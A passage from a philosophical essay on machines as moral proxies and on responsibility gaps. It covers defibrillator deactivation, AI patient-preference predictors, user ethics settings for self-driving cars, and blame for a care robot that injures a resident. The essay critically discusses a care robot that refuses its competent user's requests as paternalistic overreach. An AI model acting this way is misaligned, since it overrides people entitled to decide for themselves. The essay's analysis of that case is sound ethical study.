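Giving patients the switch carries a safety risk, because a patient might turn the device off by accident, in despair or while confused. Millar accepts that designers must guard against accidents, but he thinks that placing an expert between a competent patient and her device could be as objectionable as placing one between her and a human proxy. Pullman and Hodgkinson, in *The Curious Case of the De-ICD*, describe how slow such gatekeeping can be. A patient asked their hospital ethics service to have his defibrillator removed, although it had saved his life at least twice and he would almost certainly suffer a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years without it. The service judged him competent, yet the consultation took more than eight months. That delay may be defensible for a man who could otherwise live for years, but it would amount to a refusal for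 Jane because she is close to death.

### Does the device decide anything?

Many people would say that Jane's defibrillator isn't a proxy, because it decides nothing. To them it is a tool, and only the people who design and use tools can do right or wrong. Millar calls this view technological neutrality and associates it with the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do."

Millar's reply borrows from the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues that technologies help shape what people do and so give "material answers" to the question of how to act. A defibrillator that is on gives such an answer to the question of whether to resuscitate Jane, although it doesn't understand the question or Jane. He adds that designers need only treat the device *as if* it were a proxy, which lets them see what it does to the patient without taking a position on whether machines have minds.

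He also points out that an ideal human proxy makes no decisions either. A daughter who speaks for her unconscious father is supposed to pass on his wishes, not her own. If that is the standard, having no views of its own hardly disqualifies a device.

The "as if" reply seems good enough for the defibrillator. A critic could say that it makes the machine redundant, since all the responsibility ends up with people. Millar could agree, because calling the device a proxy is meant to make us ask which person had the authority to set it, and people who look only at causes tend not to ask that. The reply works less well where nobody chose a setting. If a car learned from recorded driving how closely to pass cyclists, one can say that it acts for the company that trained it, but the company may never have considered the choice attributed to it.

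### Norms from medicine

In his dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making* (2015), Millar explains that the comparison with healthcare is useful because doctors, courts and ethicists have argued for decades about how one person may decide for another, and designers can use the results.

The basic norm is *informed consent*. A competent patient decides about her own treatment. She must be able to understand what the treatment involves, have a reasonably full set of options, and be free from pressure, and she can change her mind at any time. Deciding for her is *paternalism*, even if the decision is good. Until well into the twentieth century, doctors commonly made these decisions for their patients and sometimes lied to them as a matter of principle.

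When a patient can no longer decide, a proxy decides for them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* distinguishes two standards for that decision. Under *substituted judgement*, the proxy chooses what the patient would have chosen, and under *best interests*, the proxy chooses what is best for the patient's overall well-being. These standards can conflict. For example, if Jane were unconscious and had never signed anything, a proxy using substituted judgement would spare her the shocks she was known to dread, but a doctor applying best interests might think another month of life was worth them.

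*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement further, into a counterfactual question (what would this patient have decided?) and a moral claim (that decision is the one to follow). Evidence about predictions is relevant only to the counterfactual question.

Even human proxies who know the patient well can find it hard to keep their own feelings out of the decision. Millar cites a Canadian case about a severely disabled seven-year-old boy who needed routine surgery to unblock a shunt that drained fluid from his brain. His parents refused because they believed the operation would only prolong his suffering. A child welfare agency took the case to court, and the Supreme Court of British Columbia found that the refusal was not in the boy's best interests. People outside the family could not easily tell whether the parents had separated his interests from their own.

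Of these norms, informed consent fits most machine proxies best. Jane is competent when she asks for the device to be turned off, and the passenger in a self-driving car is usually competent too. Both can decide in advance, though neither can at the critical moment, when Jane will be dying and the passenger will have only a fraction of a second. Others have to guess what they would have wanted only if nobody asked them beforehand.

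### How well do human proxies predict?

Millar suggests that a well-designed device might come closer to the ideal proxy than a person does, because bias, emotion and faulty reasoning affect people's decisions. To test how well people act as proxies, researchers have described a hypothetical illness to patients and asked which treatments they would want. Separately, they have asked the person who would decide for each patient to predict the answers.

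*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) combines the results of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies and 19,526 paired answers. The proxies were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random yes-or-no guesses. Proxies chosen by patients did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed. Several studies found that physicians did even worse.

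Shalowitz and colleagues found that proxies were no more accurate when they had talked with patients beforehand, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that such conversations seem mainly to make proxies less likely to say that they don't know. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review in which the median agreement was 71%, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs that linked earlier discussion to considerably higher accuracy.

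These percentages can also make proxies look better than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the proxies predicted the patients' answers correctly 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who had never met any of them could have scored higher by always answering yes. The researchers therefore also calculated kappa, a statistic that compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each group says yes. Here, chance alone would produce agreement of about 95.1%:

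kappa = (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the four scenarios, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, although overall raw agreement was 76.5%.

Shalowitz and colleagues then compared human proxies with a simple rule. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they don't want it otherwise. The rule is a generalization about Americans and uses no information about the individual patient. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the proxies 78.4%. (Both did better than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

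### AI preference predictors

This result led to proposals for a patient preference predictor, software that estimates what an incapacitated patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They wanted to survey many people about hypothetical treatments, then predict a patient's wishes from the answers of people with similar characteristics, such as age, religion and education.

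The first machine-learning version appeared in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. That is slightly above the 68% for human proxies, but the questions and participants were different, so it is safer to call the two about equal.

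Some critics object to the whole approach because it treats patients as members of a group. A devout widow of eighty may not want what most devout widows of eighty want, and even a correct guess about her would rest on other people's reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing to train a language model on data about the individual patient. As of their 2026 paper, they had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype. The most encouraging result they cite comes from outside medicine, where a language model personalised with interviews predicted people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to the consistency with which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. It is unknown whether this result carries over to questions about ventilators and feeding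 tubes.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* doubts that a model that can write like a patient will also predict her medical choices, because these are different tasks. The paper allows that a model could succeed if her messages and other writings contain statements that bear directly on the decision, but a relative might then find those statements by searching. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticizes the models for ignoring the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, all of which matter in intensive care.

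No predictor can be perfect, since patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Predictions are also hard to check in real cases. The patient can't confirm the prediction at the time and may die because of it. If she recovers, Earp and colleagues note, the illness may have changed what she wants. Researchers therefore have to compare predictions with competent people's answers to hypothetical questions, as they do for human proxies.

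The evidence so far modestly supports Millar's suggestion. People are poor at predicting one another's wishes, and software does about as well without knowing the patient personally. The defibrillator doesn't need to predict anything. If Jane sets it to off after a proper conversation, it will stay off as she instructed, while even a loving relative might lose their nerve. But the setting may be out of date, and a switch with two positions can't express a wish such as "keep me alive until my son arrives on Friday."

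Accuracy also does not settle who should decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Of these, 21 supported the idea of predictors, and the other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. But a major theme was that the proxy should determine how to make the decision, whatever the patient's preferences. Similarly, Millar writes in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* that even if 99% of users wanted a car to behave in a certain way, that would not give its designers the moral authority to build the behaviour in.

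Under the proxy model, then, a predictor is acceptable for people who can no longer be asked, but a poor substitute for asking those who can still answer. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that fits the model better. Software would draft a person's written instructions while she is still competent, and she would then correct and approve them. This would save her some work while leaving the decision to her.

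### The tunnel

Millar applies the same reasoning to cars. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), he imagines a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, approaching a narrow tunnel. A child runs into the road and trips in front of the entrance. The car can't stop in time. It can drive on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger, whom Millar later calls Sarah.

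Millar argues that Sarah should choose the car's response in advance. He thinks the tunnel problem has no objectively correct answer because the considerations on each side are too different to compare on a single scale. For Sarah, it is also an end-of-life decision. Medicine leaves such decisions to the patient, and Millar sees no reason to make an exception for cars. If the manufacturer's engineers program the car to protect its passenger, the car acts for the manufacturer. Sarah may believe that an adult ought to die for a child, in which case the car would save her in a way she finds abhorrent.

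There is some evidence that people agree with him about the engineers. In a poll that *An Ethics Evaluation Tool* cites, 77% of participants said that designers should not decide the outcome, but they split almost evenly on whether users or lawmakers should. Nearly 40% said that they would rather sacrifice themselves than the child. According to Robohub's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable who should die*, which reports results of the same poll, about 48% of respondents found the question easy, including 47% of those who would drive on and about 51% of those who would swerve. Many people on both sides are therefore confident. A poll can't establish which side is right, but any single answer that a manufacturer builds in will go against many customers' firm convictions.

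The philosopher Roger Crisp thinks there may be a right answer. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *The Tunnel Problem*, he observes that Millar would not let users choose just anything, such as the absurd option of a car that swerves only to avoid males. Crisp asks why the user's conviction should count only within a certain range if there is no right answer. He finds it simpler to suppose that a right answer lies somewhere in that range. He adds that we might still let people choose for themselves, because we don't know what it is.

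Crisp also argues for swerving. Many people think that driving on would be unjust killing, while few think it wrong for a driver to give up her own life. A driver who wants to minimise her chance of doing wrong should therefore swerve, and designers should, other things equal, program cars to swerve too. A reader replied under the post that the argument depends on the driver choosing to sacrifice herself, and that few people would approve of forcing the sacrifice on her. This seems right, and it supports Millar's position, because swerving is admirable only if Sarah had a say in it.

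If Sarah does choose, she also takes on responsibility. Lin (2014) warns in *Here's a terrible idea* that users who select an ethics setting may be solely responsible for the result. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor call such a control an "Ethical Knob" and give the manufacturer the job of enabling the choice and making sure that the car carries it out. On Millar's model, Sarah would not be solely responsible, because the designer still answers for which options the car offers, how clearly it explains them and what it does if she makes no choice.

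### Which decisions are worth asking about

A car that asked its owner about every possible crash would be unusable, and Millar accepts in his Robohub essay that some preferences are too minor to ask about. He again uses an example from hospitals. Once a patient in intensive care has consented to a course of treatment, the nurse can make many decisions about how to give it without asking again. If the treatment changes, someone must consult the patient or her proxy. Some paternalism is therefore acceptable, and the effort of asking should be proportional to the stakes.

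*An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* turns this into a form that designers can fill in. They describe a situation of use, the interests of the designer and of everyone else concerned, the possible harms, and the norms that would apply if a human did the machine's job. They then choose among four degrees of user control:

- The user gets minimal information, and designers, experts or policymakers decide.
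- The user gets detailed information, but the others still decide.
- The user chooses the setting in consultation with experts.
- The user chooses, and can override the machine, without experts.

Millar fills in the form using the case of Mia, an alcoholic who is recovering at home from a broken pelvis and arm. She can barely move, so a care robot brings her what she asks for, until it calculates that she has drunk too much and refuses to bring more. The designer has good reasons for this limit, including legal liability and the danger of another fall. But Millar compares the robot to a caregiver in Mia's own home, who would advise her about drinking and leave the decision to her. He concludes that Mia should be able to set the limit, either with experts or alone. As a safeguard, the robot could ask her to perform a task about as hard as getting up and fetching a drink, and refuse to bring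 one if she fails.

The form makes designers look at the robot from Mia's side, which they might not otherwise do. It doesn't calculate an answer, and Millar says reviewers in different places may reasonably reach different ones. The answer depends heavily on which human role the reviewer compares the robot to. Millar considers a nurse as well as a caregiver, and a reviewer who thought the nurse the better comparison might let the robot refuse sooner. He also acknowledges that the tool still needs testing in real design work.

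### The people outside the car

Mia's drinking mainly endangers Mia, and Jane's defibrillator can shock only Jane, but Sarah's car setting can kill a child who never agreed to the risk. This is the most serious problem with applying medical norms to cars, because a patient's right to decide about her own body does not extend to other people's bodies.

Millar gives Sarah authority over the setting because her life is at risk and the manufacturer's is not. But the setting also puts the child's life at risk, so the same reason would give the child authority too. Another of Crisp's readers suggests a more fitting medical comparison, in which two patients need the same donated organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Most people would choose themselves, and no hospital would regard letting one patient decide as respect for autonomy.

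Drivers would probably choose to put their own car's occupants first, which makes the problem worse. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) cites a study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which most consumers preferred to buy cars that did this. The paper argues that manufacturers must not satisfy this preference by systematically favouring occupants over people in other vehicles. If that is correct, it would be odd to let owners select the same favouritism with a knob.

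The model can partly deal with this. *An Ethics Evaluation Tool* introduces the term "moral users" for everyone whose moral situation a technology affects, whether or not they operate it. Millar applies it to Jane's partner and the paramedics who might treat her, and it would also cover the child. In a footnote about a household robot that helps its owner impress a date, he concedes that the robot could manipulate the date, who is not its principal. So he recognises that a machine can serve its user faithfully and still wrong someone else. But once the child counts, there are two people the car ought to act for, and the model has no rule for weighing one against the other. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* would add a distinction between people who are involved in a dangerous situation and people who are not. That might help to protect a bystander on the pavement, but neither this distinction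 nor the ban on sexist settings comes from the proxy relationship.

What survives, I think it is fair to say, is narrower than Millar's conclusion.

Sarah can consent to risks to herself, so she may set the car to hit the wall when it would otherwise protect her. She can't consent on the child's behalf, so a setting that moves danger from her to strangers needs some justification besides her preference. She can't consent for a friend in the passenger seat either, so she may choose the self-sacrificing setting only when she travels alone or with people who agree to it.

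The same limit applies to the car that came up behind a cyclist. A passenger who selects "relaxed" gives up a minute of her own time, which the proxy model fully entitles her to do. If she selects "brisk", she gains that minute partly by making things worse for the cyclist, so someone other than the passenger has to decide how brisk the settings may go. That could be a regulator who imposes one mandatory ethics setting on every car. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts this option with personal settings.

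Under the proxy model, the delivery robot whose maker halved its distance from pedestrians overnight was acting for the maker. The maker should at least have told the shop and asked whether it wanted the change. But even if the shop had agreed, it had no authority to accept that risk for the man whose ankle was broken.

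## Whether a person always answers for what the machine decides

The proxy model assigns responsibility to the person who chose how a machine behaves, so it is hard to apply when nobody chose. This may be the case when a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory hurts someone through behavior that its makers never intended and its users never noticed.

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes a case of this kind. A very good care home uses robots that help residents stand up from a chair. Gerontologists and physical therapists helped develop the robots, which adapt their pressure and speed to each resident's preferences. One resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way. One day this combines with the noise of a lawnmower, and the robot pulls much too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

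To make the case harder, suppose the fault had been growing for weeks. The robot had learned to speed up whenever Tom gave a certain grunt, and the lawnmower sounded enough like the grunt to set it off. Suppose also that the engineers had tested the robot thoroughly, that the regulator had checked their tests, and that David, who manages the home, had followed the instructions. We would call a human carer careless for yanking Tom out of his chair as the robot did, but in this case nobody was careless.

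Some philosophers conclude that nobody is morally responsible for Tom's injury. Others think that at least one person is always responsible, and a few think that machines could one day answer for their own decisions.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm caused by a machine for which no person meets the usual conditions of moral responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the term for learning machines in 2004. His argument goes roughly like this:

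1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it.
2. Some machines change the rules they act on while they are operating.
3. Nobody has enough control over what such a machine then does.
4. So it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible for it.

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, explains that Matthias supports the claim about lost control by showing how the designer loses control of four types of learning system. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, adds two details from Matthias. Many machine-learning methods leave much of the programming to the computer, so people often lose control well before anyone uses the system. The results can also be so opaque that the developers can't predict how the system will respond in a particular situation. They can test it, but real surroundings contain things the tests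 left out, such as lawnmowers.

In Tom's case, the engineers wrote a procedure for learning, and the robot learned the habit from Tom. David knew the robot adapted to residents but could not see what it had learned.

The claim is that nobody is responsible, which is different from not knowing who is. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, illustrate the difference with someone who steps in chewing gum on the street. Whoever dropped the gum is to blame, even though they left long ago and we don't know who they are. Lauwaert and Oimann also distinguish a responsibility gap from the problem of many hands. In a case like the Therac-25, it is hard to say how much blame each person deserves, but there are people to blame. If Matthias is right, Tom could know everything that everybody did and still find no one to blame.

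Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. A weapon that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold them responsible. He thinks the same of the commanding officer, whose orders don't fully determine what the weapon does. Punishing the weapon itself would make no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical because no human can be responsible for what they do.

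This conclusion is stronger than Matthias's. It also assumes that an act is permissible only if someone can answer for it, which is plausible for killing in war but much less so for helping people out of chairs. If David followed Sparrow's reasoning, he would send the robots back and have his staff do the heavy lifting again, which would do some harm to their health.

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) summarises John Danaher's idea of a *retribution gap*. People harmed by a human or a robot generally want to find an individual who deserves punishment. Robots aren't fit for punishment, so if no human is fully responsible for what a robot did, there is no appropriate target.

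Compensation may not satisfy people who want someone punished. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin proposed that all users of self-driving cars should share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, since they all create the same risk and only bad luck determines whose car hits somebody. Nyholm thinks many people would find this insufficient. An insurance payment would cover Tom's physiotherapy, but his daughter might still want somebody to lose their job.

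Danaher's gap exists only if Matthias's does, because if some person is to blame, there is someone to punish. If nobody is to blame, one could also conclude that the daughter's wish is understandable but mistaken, like wanting to punish someone for an earthquake. Experiments could show whom people blame, but not whom they ought to blame.

### Have people really lost control?

Several replies to Matthias deny that learning machines escape human control in the way his argument requires. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers (2009) compare computers to people who take on special duties when they act for others. They argue that this comparison is a better guide to the moral agency of computers than whether computers are intelligent or conscious.

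In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon explains the idea with the example of a stockbroker. Investors used to phone a broker, who made the trade for them. Now they can place the order on an online platform. The program still pursues the client's purpose, within limits set by people. Johnson holds that any purposes a computer has come from its designers and users. On this view, a machine can play a part in acts with moral consequences, but it can't be morally responsible for them. A traffic light does the same job as an officer directing traffic, but the two are not morally the same.

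This is close to the proxy model, and it works well for a trading platform. Tom's robot is a harder case, because neither the engineers nor Tom intended anything like the habit. Human surrogates also make mistakes that nobody intended, but if a broker mishears an order, the client can complain to the broker. A robot that mistakes a lawnmower for Tom can't answer to him for the mistake, and the comparison with brokers doesn't establish which of the people behind the robot should.

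In a 2014 paper, Johnson disputes the assumption that technology develops by its own logic towards machines nobody can control. Researchers who study technological development have found that funders, regulators, manufacturers, the media and the public all influence the result. A responsibility gap would arise only if people released a machine they could neither understand nor control and also accepted an arrangement under which nobody answers for it. Johnson's main point is that releasing such a machine doesn't commit anyone to accepting that arrangement. Accountability is a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation and may face consequences, and people set its terms. They have good reason to keep humans accountable, because this puts pressure on developers to make machines safe. Johnson also worries that talking about gaps as if they were inevitable makes people comfortable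 with them.

Her argument is a reason to re-examine whether everyone in the care home took reasonable care. The engineers could have stopped the robot from learning after its first week with a resident, or limited how hard it could pull. If a cheap limit would have prevented the injury, they were probably negligent and there is no gap. The same may be true of many supposed gaps. But a robot strong enough to lift a heavy man can also hurt a frail one, so any useful limit would leave some risk.

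The argument is an incomplete reply to Matthias. It shows that people can always arrange for somebody to answer for what a machine decides, but not that such an arrangement would be just. Matthias claimed that holding people responsible for what they couldn't control would conflict with our sense of justice.

Nyholm questions how independent the machines are. He points out that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anybody. If you choose to use a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm, you can't predict what it will do, but you are responsible for the harm it causes. There would be a responsibility gap only if the machine were an agent acting on its own.

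Nyholm considers a self-driving car a modest kind of agent because it pursues goals and follows traffic rules. But people give it those goals, supervise it and can stop it or change its software, so he regards its driving as a collaboration in which humans are in charge. He compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work under the adult's supervision, but we would hold the adult responsible.

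To find the adult's counterpart, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. There can be more than one such person. If a company monitors and updates a car it has sold, the owner chooses where to go and the company determines how the car gets there, so the car collaborates with both. For Tom's robot, the counterparts are the maker, which could change the software, and David, who could take the robot out of service.

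The bank robbery is a poor guide to accidents, though, because the adult wanted the bank robbed, whereas nobody wanted or even tolerated what happened to Tom. Nyholm's questions help identify who might be responsible, but they don't show that those people are to blame for something they couldn't have foreseen. His argument also covers only machines that people can still stop or update, and he concedes that real gaps could appear if people completely lost control of a machine and could not switch it off.

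### Accidents with instruments

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees with Nyholm that people supervise these machines but denies that people collaborate with them, because acting together takes capacities that current AI probably lacks. It is simpler to say that people use the machines as instruments. Something that makes decisions can still be an instrument, since we already use animals this way.

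Köhler's best example is a police attack dog. Whoever trains and sells the dog must prepare it well enough for the job, make sure its handler can control it, and warn the handler about the risks. The handler must keep it from harming bystanders and must not use it where the danger is too great. If the dog bites a passer-by because one of them neglected these duties, that person is responsible. Similar duties apply to people who design and use AI, and they should be stricter, since designers have much more control over a machine than breeders have over a dog.

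Köhler also distinguishes two things people may mean by calling a machine unpredictable. They may mean that nobody can predict what it will do at all. This is harmless in a strong chess engine, whose moves can't hurt anyone, but sending an equally unpredictable armed robot into battle would be reckless, and whoever sent it would clearly be responsible for the result. Or they may mean that the machine is reliable but its makers can't completely rule out harm, which is also true of a well-trained dog and most useful tools.

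Tom's robot is like the well-trained dog. If the risk was low enough and everyone took due care, Köhler would call the injury an accident. It is proper to think that no one is responsible for an accident, and Köhler doesn't count it as a responsibility gap.

This agrees with how we treat human accidents. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a careful scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison, killing several colleagues. She caused their deaths, but nobody would insist that someone must be to blame.

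A defender of the gap could reply that stumbling isn't a way of doing one's job, while pulling Tom up was the robot's job. It pulled too hard because it had misread him. We would blame a carer for that sort of mistake, but by replacing the carer, the home had removed the person who could have been to blame.

I find it hard to see why this loss matters by itself. Suppose that carers injure ten residents a year through carelessness and that robots would injure two, with nobody at fault. Having somebody to blame is worth something to the carers' ten victims, but hardly enough to justify eight more injuries. The loss matters more if the prospect of blame kept people careful, or if the robots' victims get no explanation because everybody involved can truthfully say they did nothing wrong.

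### Tracing responsibility back to the principal

Porter accepts that sometimes nobody controls or foresees what a machine does, but she denies that this excuses anyone, because people can be responsible for what happens after they have given up control. A drunk driver who hits a child may have had little control over the car at that moment. The injury is still the driver's doing in the morally relevant sense, because the driver chose to drink and then to drive.

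According to Porter, people who put an autonomous machine to work knowingly give up control by delegating to it. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting stops controlling how the assistant does it. Giving up that control is the point of delegating, so the manager can hardly use it as an excuse. Porter's principle is that what a proxy brings about is "as morally attributable" to its principals as if they had acted personally.

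The principle rests on three features of delegation. The principal starts the task, the proxy takes somebody's place in carrying it out, and the principal authorises the proxy to do so. Starting something is not enough to make you responsible for what follows. If you organise a cricket match, you are not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. But a proxy acts in your place and with your authority, so what it does counts as done in your name.

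For this reason Porter rejects the view that an autonomous machine is just another tool. People decide in advance exactly what a washing machine will do, but their instructions to an adaptive robot leave part of its behaviour open, and the robot fills in that part while it works. The robot only has to do a task that would require a human to make decisions, even if it makes none itself in any rich sense. Porter thinks that someone who treats the robot as a tool can say that makers and users ought to absorb the blame for unforeseen harm, but can't explain why they would deserve it.

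Köhler would answer that the dog handler's duties already explain what people deserve, and that people who have fulfilled those duties deserve nothing. The disagreement is therefore about those people.

In Porter's account, a machine usually has more than one principal. It takes the place of the user, or of a worker the user would otherwise have sent, but the way it does the job represents the decisions of the people who built it. This helps the proxy model cover behaviour that nobody chose, because the model requires only that people chose to have a machine fill in the details.

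Porter looks for these people at three points where somebody makes a final decision. She works out tests for a self-driving car, and the table applies them to Tom's case.

| Decision | Who made it | When that person would be to blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To declare the robot ready for use | The engineers who signed it off | They tested it carelessly, or mainly wanted to sell as many cheap robots as possible |
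| To approve it for care homes | Officials at the regulator | They accepted too much risk, or wanted to show off the country's technology |
| To put it to work | David | He was careless, or his reasons were too weak to justify the risk to residents |

All three sets of people in the middle column must answer for Tom's injury, in the sense that he can demand that they justify exposing him to the risk. Whether they are also to blame depends on their justification. To avoid blame, they must have taken proper care, considered whether the risk was fair (for example, whether the people exposed to it also benefit and whether they could avoid it), and had a purpose good enough to justify it. The robots help residents stand and spare the staff exhausting work, and the residents who bear the risk also get much of the benefit, so probably nobody is to blame for Tom's injury.

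Porter acknowledges that these tests are demanding. Her example is Jacinta, whose self-driving car hits a child on the way to the supermarket. Jacinta was using the car where the regulator had approved it and was not clearly negligent. She may be blameless if she chose it to reduce pollution or because it was safer, but she shares the blame if she was only enjoying a new toy. This seems harsh, because we wouldn't normally blame an equally careful driver for hitting a child on a pleasure trip in an ordinary car. Porter replies that the machine exposes people to a special kind of risk, since it may do surprising things that its user can't control and a human driver might never do. That is a good reason for stricter standards while self-driving cars are unproven, but a weaker one if they hit fewer children than human drivers do.

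Another difficulty is that we can naturally trace the blame for the drunk driver's crash back to the drinking, but David did nothing wrong earlier that we could trace blame to. Porter, who writes that "gaps in blame do not entail gaps in responsibility," can answer that her principle traces only the duty to justify oneself, and that blame needs a separate argument.

Someone who believes in the gap might take this as a concession. Matthias asked whom we could justly hold responsible, and Danaher asked whom we could punish. If the answer to Danaher is "nobody", then his gap remains, and Porter has shown that something else partly fills it. I think that reading is right, and her point is still valuable. On Köhler's view, David could just tell Tom it was bad luck, but on Porter's he would have to explain why he thought the robots were worth the risk, and Tom could tell him he was wrong.

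### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Goetze reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. He accepts that it may be impossible to show that anyone deserves blame for what an autonomous system did, but argues that some people must still take responsibility for it.

His model is *vicarious moral responsibility*, a person's moral responsibility for the behaviour of someone or something else. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. We expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin isn't hurt and help clean up. They didn't pour the gravy, and they may have brought up the child well. But if they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, we would think they had failed to understand something about being parents.

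Goetze also uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We try to comfort the driver, but we would be disturbed if he felt no worse than a bystander. In both examples, it is unclear exactly where the person's own agency ends. Goetze calls this relationship *moral entanglement*, and it gives people reasons to do some of what they would have to do if they were at fault.

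The engineers are entangled with Tom's robot because they chose the training data, decided what the system should aim for and judged when it had learned enough. The robot's behaviour reflects their intentions even though they never intended the habit. They should apologise to Tom, explain what went wrong as well as they can, help make up for it, and change the robots so it doesn't happen to somebody else. David has similar reasons, since he decided where the robot would work and whom it would lift.

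This differs from vicarious liability in law, under which an employer has to pay but needn't apologise or feel anything. It also differs from strict liability, which Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini suggested as a way round the gap. Goetze thinks strict liability may be good policy but solves the wrong problem, because it leaves open how we should regard the people who pay.

The proposal covers much of what Tom needs. Somebody visits him, tells him about the grunt and the lawnmower, and fixes the robots. The proposal doesn't give his daughter anybody to punish, and Goetze doesn't claim it does.

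The weakest point of Goetze's account is how it measures the duty. Goetze holds that entanglement is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity, so that parents usually owe more for their children's behaviour than citizens owe for their country's. Oddly, this implies that an engineer who lives for robotics would owe Tom more than would a colleague who did the same work but cares only about the salary. Goetze can partly avoid this by pointing out that both engineers have the same professional role, and that engineers are often best placed to prevent or correct the harm. But then the role and the ability to help explain most of the duty, and identity adds little.

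The duty may also fall on the wrong people. An engineer can apologise, but only the company can pay for a recall. If the company sends a junior engineer to apologise and changes nothing, someone has taken responsibility but Tom's neighbour is still in danger.

### Could the machine answer?

Sparrow dismissed the machine as a candidate because it can't suffer. Some philosophers think that he and others dismissed it too quickly.

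In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that a moral agent doesn't need a mind. They define an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm. They separate being *accountable*, which means being the source of the good or harm, from being *responsible*, which involves deserving praise or blame. In their view, machines can be accountable without being responsible, and the right response to an accountable machine is to modify, disconnect or delete it.

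Tom's robot would qualify as a moral agent under this definition, since it responds to him, acts without being told to each time, and changes how it lifts. But that does little for Tom, because everyone already agrees that the robot caused the injury and that somebody should repair it. Porter also proposes a test that any such definition could fail: it must not count a mosquito that gives a sleeping person malaria as a moral agent. A mosquito pursues goals and does terrible harm, but not for moral reasons. If we would call the mosquito dangerous without judging it morally, the same seems right for the robot.

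Christian List made a more demanding proposal in 2021, based on a comparison with corporations. A company isn't human, but it can have aims, form judgements and act on them, and we hold it responsible for what it does. List argues that an AI system could be responsible in the same way if it faced a morally significant choice, could judge its options morally and had the control to act on those judgements. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to work as moral agents or there is an arrangement for someone else to take on the liability.

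Tom's robot fails this test because it can't judge whether it is right to pull a frail man harder. The comparison with companies also has a limit. Porter observes that victims who are told a corporation is responsible will probably ask who made the decisions and why. Unlike a corporation, an AI system might not have people who can answer that.

Thomas Hellström has pointed out that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, works somewhat like praise and blame. Goetze replies that this is like retraining a badly raised dog. We may succeed in changing the dog, but we are managing it rather than holding it responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann add that blame makes sense only if its target can be affected by it, mentally or physically. They think that current machines don't meet this condition, which makes blaming a computer, in Goetze's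 comparison, like Xerxes whipping the sea for the bad weather. Meeting the condition isn't enough for responsibility, because a dog can feel pain and we still don't hold it responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

Neither objection shows that machines could never be responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann note that moral practices have changed a great deal. Porter thinks a future system might learn to act out of real concern for others and would then bear a small share of responsibility.

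### AI systems without an owner

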